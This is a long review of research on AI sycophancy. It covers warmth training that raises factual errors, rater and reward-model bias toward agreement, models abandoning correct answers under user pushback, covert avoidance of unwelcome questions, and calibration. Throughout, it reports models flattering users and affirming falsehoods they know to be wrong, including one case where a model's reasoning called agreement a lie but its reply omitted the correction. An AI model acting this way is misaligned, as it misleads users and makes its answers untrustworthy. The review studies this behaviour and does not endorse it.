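The abstract of the Nature paper gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the 7.43-point average. The results for individual models suggest that this range describes the worse cases. Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of the combinations of model and message type, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen 32B. The largest fall was 27.5 points, for Qwen 32B when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the experiment, lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions.

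Press summaries made the range more confusing. The university's summary keeps the percentage points, but Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the institute's press release that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* says they are 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors, which is a different measure. For example, GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose from about 8% to 12%, which is 4 percentage points but a relative increase of 50%. Read literally, "10 to 30 percent more likely" understates the average relative increase of 60%, while "10 to 30 points" overstates the average rise in the error rate.

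According to the summaries, warm models are also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. This is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures.

### Ruling out other causes

The researchers tested whether the warm copies had become less capable overall. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed little, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

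General damage to the models is a poor explanation for the errors, because Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions but none on MMLU, while Llama 8B lost the most on MMLU and almost none on plain questions. MMLU only requires a choice between given answers, and a word problem has a single number as its answer, so a friendly manner has less opportunity to change the content. But the researchers didn't add sad remarks or false beliefs to the MMLU questions or word problems, so the scores don't show whether a warm model would still do a distressed student's arithmetic correctly.

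The warm models' shorter replies explain very little of their increase in errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. With length held constant, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be cold instead of warm. They used the same conversations, which they had GPT-4o rewrite in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. This is close to the control needed for the comparison with domestication.

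According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact it lost while making a reply warmer would probably be missing from the cold reply too, so faulty rewriting is an unlikely cause of the difference. But the control left out Mistral-Small, which had lost the most on plain questions, and the researchers trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because the cold model's training was less stable. The cold style is also concise and direct, which may help a model commit to an answer and so make the warm style look worse by comparison.

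Refusals complicate the medical results. The researchers left them out of the scores, except in Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. Across all versions of the medical questions, the original Llama 70B refused 633 times and the warm copy 50 times. For Llama 8B, refusals fell from 708 to 56. The other three models rarely refused before or after training. If the original Llama models tended to refuse the hardest questions, some of the extra errors came from the warm copies attempting questions that the originals had refused.

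Finally, the researchers instructed Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o to be warm without changing their weights. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. On plain questions, the instruction lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 4 points but raised Llama 70B's by about as much. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B.

Instructing a model to be warm doesn't change its weights, so at least some of the errors warm models make are on questions they have the knowledge to answer correctly. Together with the steady MMLU and GSM8K scores, this suggests that warmth training mostly preserved the models' general ability but changed how they used it in open-ended answers. Agreement with the user can't fully explain the errors, because they also rose on trivia questions where the user had expressed no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues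 suggest that when people write warmly, they often soften the truth and avoid disagreement. A model that learns to write more warmly may learn to do the same.

The experiment is weaker evidence about preference tuning, because it trained the models to imitate rewritten replies rather than rewarding them for answers that people preferred. A developer who uses rewards could reward accuracy as well as warmth. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice.

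### Agreeable characters

Many chatbots play characters, and a character can be agreeable without any retraining. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters play each one. To measure a character's agreeableness, they asked the model to rate how well 40 personality questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the character.

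Each character then responded to 4,950 opinions on subjects such as ethics and politics, usually followed by a question like "Don't you agree?". A keyword-matching program scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user significantly more often. The correlations in these models ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was negative in Gemma 3 1B (−0.20), Yi 6B (−0.29) and GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48). Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played.

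The same nine models agreed with users less often on average when playing a character than when acting as a generic assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score fell from 0.36 as the assistant to 0.05 in character. Nearly all of its characters, including very agreeable ones, were less sycophantic by this measure than the assistant. Although agreeable roles make these models more sycophantic than disagreeable roles do, they may still make them less sycophantic than having no role.

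The study provides little evidence about accuracy, because most of the opinions in it can't be judged correct or incorrect. The correlation also follows partly from the questionnaire, which asks whether a character avoids conflict. A model that plays a conflict-avoiding character well should disagree less, so a high correlation could reflect accurate role-play as much as sycophancy.

### A reply with a neutral control

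Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Nature study lacked an essential comparison with a model trained on the same conversations in their original wording. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two copies of each of three 8-billion-parameter models, one on the original ChatGPT replies and the other on warm rewrites. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, first for the copy trained on the original wording and then for the warm copy.

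| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

On the first three tests, which also appear in the Nature study, both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from the mismatch between old multi-turn chats and the short factual questions in the tests. This fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar training text can lower a model's scores regardless of what the text teaches.

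The result seriously challenges the Nature study but doesn't overturn it. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and they mostly didn't. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for the open models in the Nature study, which may have done more general damage. They also used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on TriviaQA they accepted only answers that matched the expected wording. The Nature study found its effect in free-form answers and saw little change on multiple-choice MMLU, except in Llama 8B.

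In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the model reads a user's profile and opinion and then answers a multiple-choice question. The original Llama 3.1 already chose the user's answer 96% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected any harm from warmth. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train larger models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then grade their free-form answers to prompts with and without a user's false belief.

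### Training warmth without the errors

Shi and colleagues also tried to make models warm with less loss of accuracy. They collected 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests, including mathematics, medicine and counselling questions, and had GPT-4o answer them all warmly. After training on these answers, none of the three models lost more than 4 points on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

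Part of this success may come from practice, since some examples came from the training portions of GSM8K and MedQA. The models also gained less warmth. On a five-point scale for empathy in counselling, Llama 3.1 improved by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on the larger set of warm chats, and Qwen3 got worse. Honesty still fell on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It dropped by 23 points in Llama 3.1, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues didn't train a neutral version on these examples, so the drop can't be attributed to warmth alone, but it is the kind of harm one would expect from the Nature study's findings.

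Another version used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one when the user was wrong, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Honesty then fell by only 8 points in Llama 3.1 and 6 in DeepSeek-R1, and rose by 20 in Qwen3. Llama 3.1 chose an answer other than the user's 9.6% of the time, a clear improvement from 3.7%, but it still agreed with the user in more than 90% of cases.

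Warmth training did not make these models' accuracy more sensitive to users' emotions. When Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to TriviaQA questions, accuracy fell by 4 points in the original Llama 3.1 and by 5 in the warm copy. On medical reasoning, accuracy fell by 14 points in the original and by 4 in the warm copy. The original sometimes referred upset users to crisis services instead of answering their question.

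Only one of their experiments used rewards, which makes it the closest to preference tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring the empathy of its replies. The reward also rated qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but nothing checked the answers against a reference. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on the five-point scale. GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores didn't change, MedQA rose by 2 points, and TriviaQA and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points. Again, general reasoning didn't decline, but factual recall and honesty did. This was a single training run on a small model, though, and 6 points on MASK is only seven or eight questions.

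A prompt can make a model warmer without making it less accurate, but the gain in warmth is smaller. The warmth prompt from the Nature study lowered GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%, perhaps partly because chatty answers didn't match the expected wording. A prompt that allowed warmth but forbade agreeing with false claims left the score about the same, at 73.6%, but raised the empathy score only from 3.67 to 3.79, compared with 4.34 for the Nature study's prompt.

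Newer models show a similar trade-off. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where users needed either correction or well-founded reassurance. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed significantly more often to give warranted reassurance. In a smaller test of four models, a prompt that asked for accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

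## Willingness to disagree

Warmth training made chatbots more likely to accept a user's mistaken beliefs, but models without this training do it too. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. It is a problem even when a model's reasoning is intact, because a model that can identify a user's error doesn't help the user unless it points the error out.

### When agreement is a mistake

Sycophancy is inappropriate agreement. If a user says that 51 isn't prime, a model should agree, because 51 is 3 times 17. If the user insists that 51 is prime, agreeing is sycophantic. The reply could be "Yes, you're right" in both cases, so counting how often a model agrees doesn't measure sycophancy.

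*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, uses a grader model to judge whether the user's claim is valid, then place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Religious beliefs and accounts of private experience have their own categories, so a model isn't expected to correct someone's faith or grief. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

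A model can also flatter a user while contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". The paper calls this social sycophancy because the model affirms the person rather than a claim.

Some movement towards the user's view is reasonable, since an opinion is evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A rather than B, and a user who is right about 60% of such questions says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A should fall from 4 to about 2.7, or a probability of 73%. The model should be a little less sure but still answer A. If the user repeats the opinion without a new reason, the model's confidence should not change again. Northeastern University's *The AI industry has a problem* describes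 research in which models adopted users' beliefs too readily, which made errors of this kind more likely.

### What raters reward

Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with model size and with RLHF, according to *Not One Belief* (2026). In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic then made the first systematic case that human preferences were partly to blame. They tested five assistants, which *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies as two early versions of Claude, two of OpenAI's GPT models and one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The assistants judged a piece of writing more favourably if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably if the user disliked it.

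Sharma and colleagues examined the human choices that developers use for preference tuning. People were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's stated views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Sometimes both people and reward models preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one, as TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) recounts.

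Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who try two models side by side. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

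| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak. The two replies were most often equally agreeable, and raters favoured agreement in many cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that people teach models to flatter them.

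The Chatbot Arena results fit that conclusion less well. Voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. A small average can therefore hide a strong preference for flattery in the disputes where people most need an outside view. Community Alignment, however, shows that human raters don't always reward flattery. The study graded existing preferences but didn't train models on them, so it can't show how much sycophancy each dataset would cause.

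In practice, preference tuning can certainly increase sycophancy, which more than doubled at that stage in the smaller Olmo 3.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one reward and every correcting answer has another. The training objective described earlier then gives

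new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

When two replies in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time before tuning. With the same rater preference, the effect of tuning depends on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Tuning raises the rate of agreement to 34% when β is 0.5 and to 90% when β is 0.1.

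The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it never does, there is nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect largely disappears when the model is confident of the right answer. But heavy optimisation can still amplify a rare flattering answer. In the same example, a model that agreed 1% of the time would agree 2% of the time with β at 0.5, and 28% with β at 0.1.

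Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so average rewards can be misleading. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they get 3. Corrections then have a much higher average reward than agreeing answers. If a model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, lighter tuning (β = 0.5) lowers that rate to about 15%, but heavier tuning (β = 0.25) raises it to 88% because it strongly favors the few charming answers. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly tuned model, would miss this increase.

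Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. So stronger optimisation isn't harmful in itself, and it should reduce sycophancy on most of these questions. Still, a model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned model it started from.

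Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its voters strongly favoured agreement on personal and moral questions. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the idea directly.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because ChatGPT had become noticeably more sycophantic. In OpenAI's account, which TWiT summarises, several changes had together weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI wrote "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

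According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals did not detect the change, as one would expect if the tests measured whether users liked the answers. Sycophancy also seems to depend on the balance between rewards, since earlier versions of GPT-4o had gone through preference tuning without becoming so flattering.

### Written instructions and user profiles

Many developers now replace human raters with a judge model and a written rubric that describes a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether well-meant rubrics could also reward flattery. From about 3,600 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

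For each value, one copy of Llama 3.2 3B was trained with a rubric that stressed the value and another with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at almost 6 points.

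The effect is consistent but small compared with the model's overall sycophancy rate, which was 37.9% even with a neutral rubric. The researchers had also chosen the values because they looked risky. When they picked 20 values at random, some rubrics raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

Many assistants store details about a user and add them to later prompts. This doesn't change a model's weights, but it led to a larger increase in agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

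The users and their profiles were synthetic. Researchers at Penn State and MIT studied 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. They also report that personalisation can make a chatbot more likely to agree with its user during long conversations.

Comparing a base model with a chatbot in everyday use could therefore overstate how much sycophancy comes from preference tuning, because some of it comes from the prompt. The two causes may also work together, if tuning trains a model to please people and a user profile in the prompt shows what this person would like to hear. Models were already more than twice as likely to agree inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) as with those who seemed open to it (14%).

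### Repeated pushback

In November 2026 the University of Cincinnati publicised research with Texas A&M, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP, in which repeated pushback could get chatbots to endorse obvious falsehoods such as a flat Earth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the same two universities, measured how resistance weakens in longer conversations. One AI played a confident but mistaken user who argued with another AI for up to 25 turns. The simulated user wrote one sentence per turn, had to make a new argument each time and could never concede. It could choose from 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion and claims that everybody knows this.

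Half of the 200 conversations with each model began with a question that assumed something false, and the other half with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A model counted as having collapsed if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, but not if it only gave advice that took the belief for granted.

| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
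|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly even at the start. In the remaining cases, the model first gave the correct answer and then abandoned it.

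The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually still knew the right answer when they gave in to the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights weigh them. In its reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Among the models whose reasoning was visible, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89% of collapses, so tuning evidently hadn't erased the knowledge in those cases.

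All four commercial models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues think this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't give them comparable training in defending a fact against a stubborn user. If so, developers can train models to be willing to disagree, but have done so unevenly.

Emotional appeals seemed to weaken the model's position most often. It weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. This fits the finding that warm models made more mistakes when users were sad. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already starting to concede.

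These rates were measured against an unusually persistent opponent. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed script, DeepSeek collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations, down from 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own, although its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 turns.

In another test, described in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026), seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Low rates per response can still add up over a long conversation. If each of 25 replies had an independent 12.3% chance of affirming the falsehood, 96% of conversations would contain at least one such reply. At 0.08%, 2% would. Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Tang and colleagues ended a conversation at the first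 collapse, so a model that would have corrected itself a moment later still counted as having given in.

### What a changed answer means

A model that changes its answer after pushback may be correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that the usual measure, the share of answers that change, doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. In their arithmetic tests, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

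They also ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven commercial models, mostly about whether an action was wrong. Some users pushed back by stating the opposite opinion, and others only questioned the answer. Each exchange had a matching one without pushback, to account for answers that would have changed anyway. A model's response to one kind of pushback barely predicted its response to the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the dispute (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points).

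Models were much easier to sway when they were uncertain. After a confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict about 26 percentage points more often on average, but 92 points more often on the ten dilemmas where its own answers had been most divided. Some of this may be reasonable, since an uncertain judge should pay more attention to other people's opinions, and these dilemmas had no agreed right answer. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdicts even on the dilemmas it was least sure about, which could be firmness or stubbornness.

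Pushback can clearly make a model less accurate on questions that have a right answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42 to 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12 to 14% of the time. If the larger model had started with half its answers right and the user had disputed every answer, at most about 35% would have been right afterwards. Much larger models may do better, but the test shows why both kinds of switch matter.

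The user's exact words also matter. For short factual questions, *Not One Belief* attributes almost all of the effect to the wrong answer that the user names, and very little to the statement that the model is mistaken. If merely seeing a wrong answer sways a model, one agent's error could spread through a team of AI agents in much the same way as a user's, even though agents have no feelings to protect. To separate conformity from politeness, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer as coming from a user, from several agents or from nobody in particular.

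Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. UNESCO and University College London reported in November 2026 that 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way. In TWiT's test, GPT-6 was challenged three times on each of two correct answers, that Canberra is Australia's capital and that 51 isn't prime, and didn't change either.

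### False theorems and unwelcome questions

A user's request can also contain an error that the user never argues for. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, asks models to prove subtly flawed theorems. A sycophantic answer offers a proof of the false statement instead of pointing out the flaw. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are 50% More Sycophantic Than Humans* gives rates of sycophantic answers from 29% for GPT-5 to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

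Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, because a model can't object to a flaw it doesn't detect. But asking the models to check the statement before proving it reduced DeepSeek's sycophantic answers by 34%, so at least that part of the problem came from not checking. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably detect more of the flaws because mathematical ability has improved so much since then.

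Models also tend to answer unanswerable questions instead of saying that they can't be answered. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), models gave a number in more than half of the cases where a question couldn't be answered. The study suggests that RLHF is responsible because it rewards helpfulness over withholding an answer, but it didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so a base model might well give a number too.

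Given a choice, models avoid some disagreements altogether. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models repeatedly choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The penalty was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose the uncomfortable question only about 14% of the time if the two were otherwise equally attractive. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Ordinary tests can't detect it because they don't let the model choose the question. An agent that plans its own work could put off the part that brings bad news, though a chatbot that has to answer whatever a user asks might not be affected.

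### Why people prefer the flattering version

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on questions about personal conduct. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", seems to mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 49% would only raise the rate from 39% to 58%.

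The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had decided that the poster was wrong. The human rate on these posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so the comparison makes people look more consistent than they are. On the advice questions, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed the user's action nor clearly declined to endorse it, which left only 885 of about 3,000 replies for a typical model.

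Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants who got sycophantic replies felt more certain they were right, by 25% in the live chat and up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

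Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They don't seem to have recognised the flattery. TWiT notes that they rated both versions as about equally objective, and that the models rarely said "you're right" outright and often used neutral, academic language. A reply that takes your side in a measured tone can easily pass for a fair judgement. People who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly influenced by it.

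Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these effects. So although training a model to sound warm can make it more sycophantic, making a sycophantic model sound colder won't protect its users.

These results help to explain the uneven preferences in the Meta study. People hardly favour agreeable answers on average across all subjects, but they do favour them about their own quarrels. A company that trains a model on satisfied users' ratings would be training it on both preferences. The experiments covered only brief conversations, and the researcher Dana Calacci told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

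### Levels in recent models

Developers now report sycophancy in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 scored 1.77. Wu and colleagues report these figures, which come from about 4,000 automated investigations of each model.

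An average so close to the bottom of the scale suggests that blatant flattery has become rare in that kind of test. It doesn't contradict the high rates of collapse in *SPINE*, because a test of unprompted behavior leaves out most of what happens when a user argues for 25 turns. The two tests also use different scales and definitions, so their scores can't be compared.

### Remedies and stubbornness

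The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic. In the simple example above, the penalty equals the raters' bias of 0.36, and agreement with the false belief stays at 20%. The penalty wouldn't remove sycophancy the model had before tuning. They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

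The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know when the user is wrong. Suppose a developer instead penalises all agreement by 1 point, with β at 0.5. A model that used to agree with a correct user 80% of the time would now agree only 35% of the time, if nothing else in the reward favoured agreement. The model would still look much less sycophantic on a test where users are always wrong.

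SYCON Bench puts models through five rounds of pushback but never gives them a valid reason to change position, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *FIGS* points out that the benchmark therefore gives the same score to a model that resists empty pressure and one that ignores good arguments.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests models for both sycophancy and stubbornness. It starts with questions that a model answers correctly, then adds pressure from the user, a passage that supports a different answer, or both. Adopting the user's answer counts as sycophancy, and keeping the original answer despite the passage counts as stubbornness. As a remedy, the paper proposes adjusting the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the prompt influences the answer. However, the passages are false by design, so a model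 that correctly rejected one would count as stubborn.

Other remedies change the training data or the prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on simple artificial examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for the kinds of claim where raters reward unwarranted agreement, and leaving out a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. Asking a model to check a claim first, as with the false theorems, takes almost no effort.

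Remedies can also go too far. In the *FIGS* tests, telling models to put accuracy first made most of them worse at giving warranted reassurance, so a remedy may remove some agreement that users deserve. To find out how much, researchers would have to test each remedy on both users who are right and users who are wrong, with both groups pushing back equally firmly.

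## Calibration of confidence

The more likely a model's answer is to be right, the less readily the model should change it when a user objects. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches that likelihood, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Base models often come close to this on multiple-choice questions. Tuned models are usually overconfident, even when they get more questions right than base models, and researchers disagree about which stage of tuning is responsible.

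### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right (80%), and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right (40%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

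A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in this example got six out of ten answers right, so if its confidence had been 60% every time, its ECE would have been 0, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.71 for the original ten answers and would be 0.5 if the confidence were always 60%.

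Confidence can mean three things in these studies. Token probability is the probability the model gives to an answer, such as "B", before writing it. Agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that mean the same thing. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly high". When the model's probabilities are concentrated on fewer answers, token probability and agreement both rise, because repeated answers are sampled from those probabilities. Stated confidence is ordinary text, so preference tuning can also raise it separately by rewarding answers that sound sure.

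### Early measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model assigned to the options closely matched how often they were correct. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the model chose that option too rarely.

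The same researchers found very poor calibration in a brief experiment with RLHF models. The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training, which included RLHF. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. That is a tenfold increase, but it started from an almost perfect score and was measured on a single subset of MMLU. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed during the same training, so its probabilities became less reliable without its answers getting worse.

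Tuning does not always worsen calibration. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?* (2024) found some combinations of model and task in which expected calibration error fell after tuning.

### Measurements from 2026

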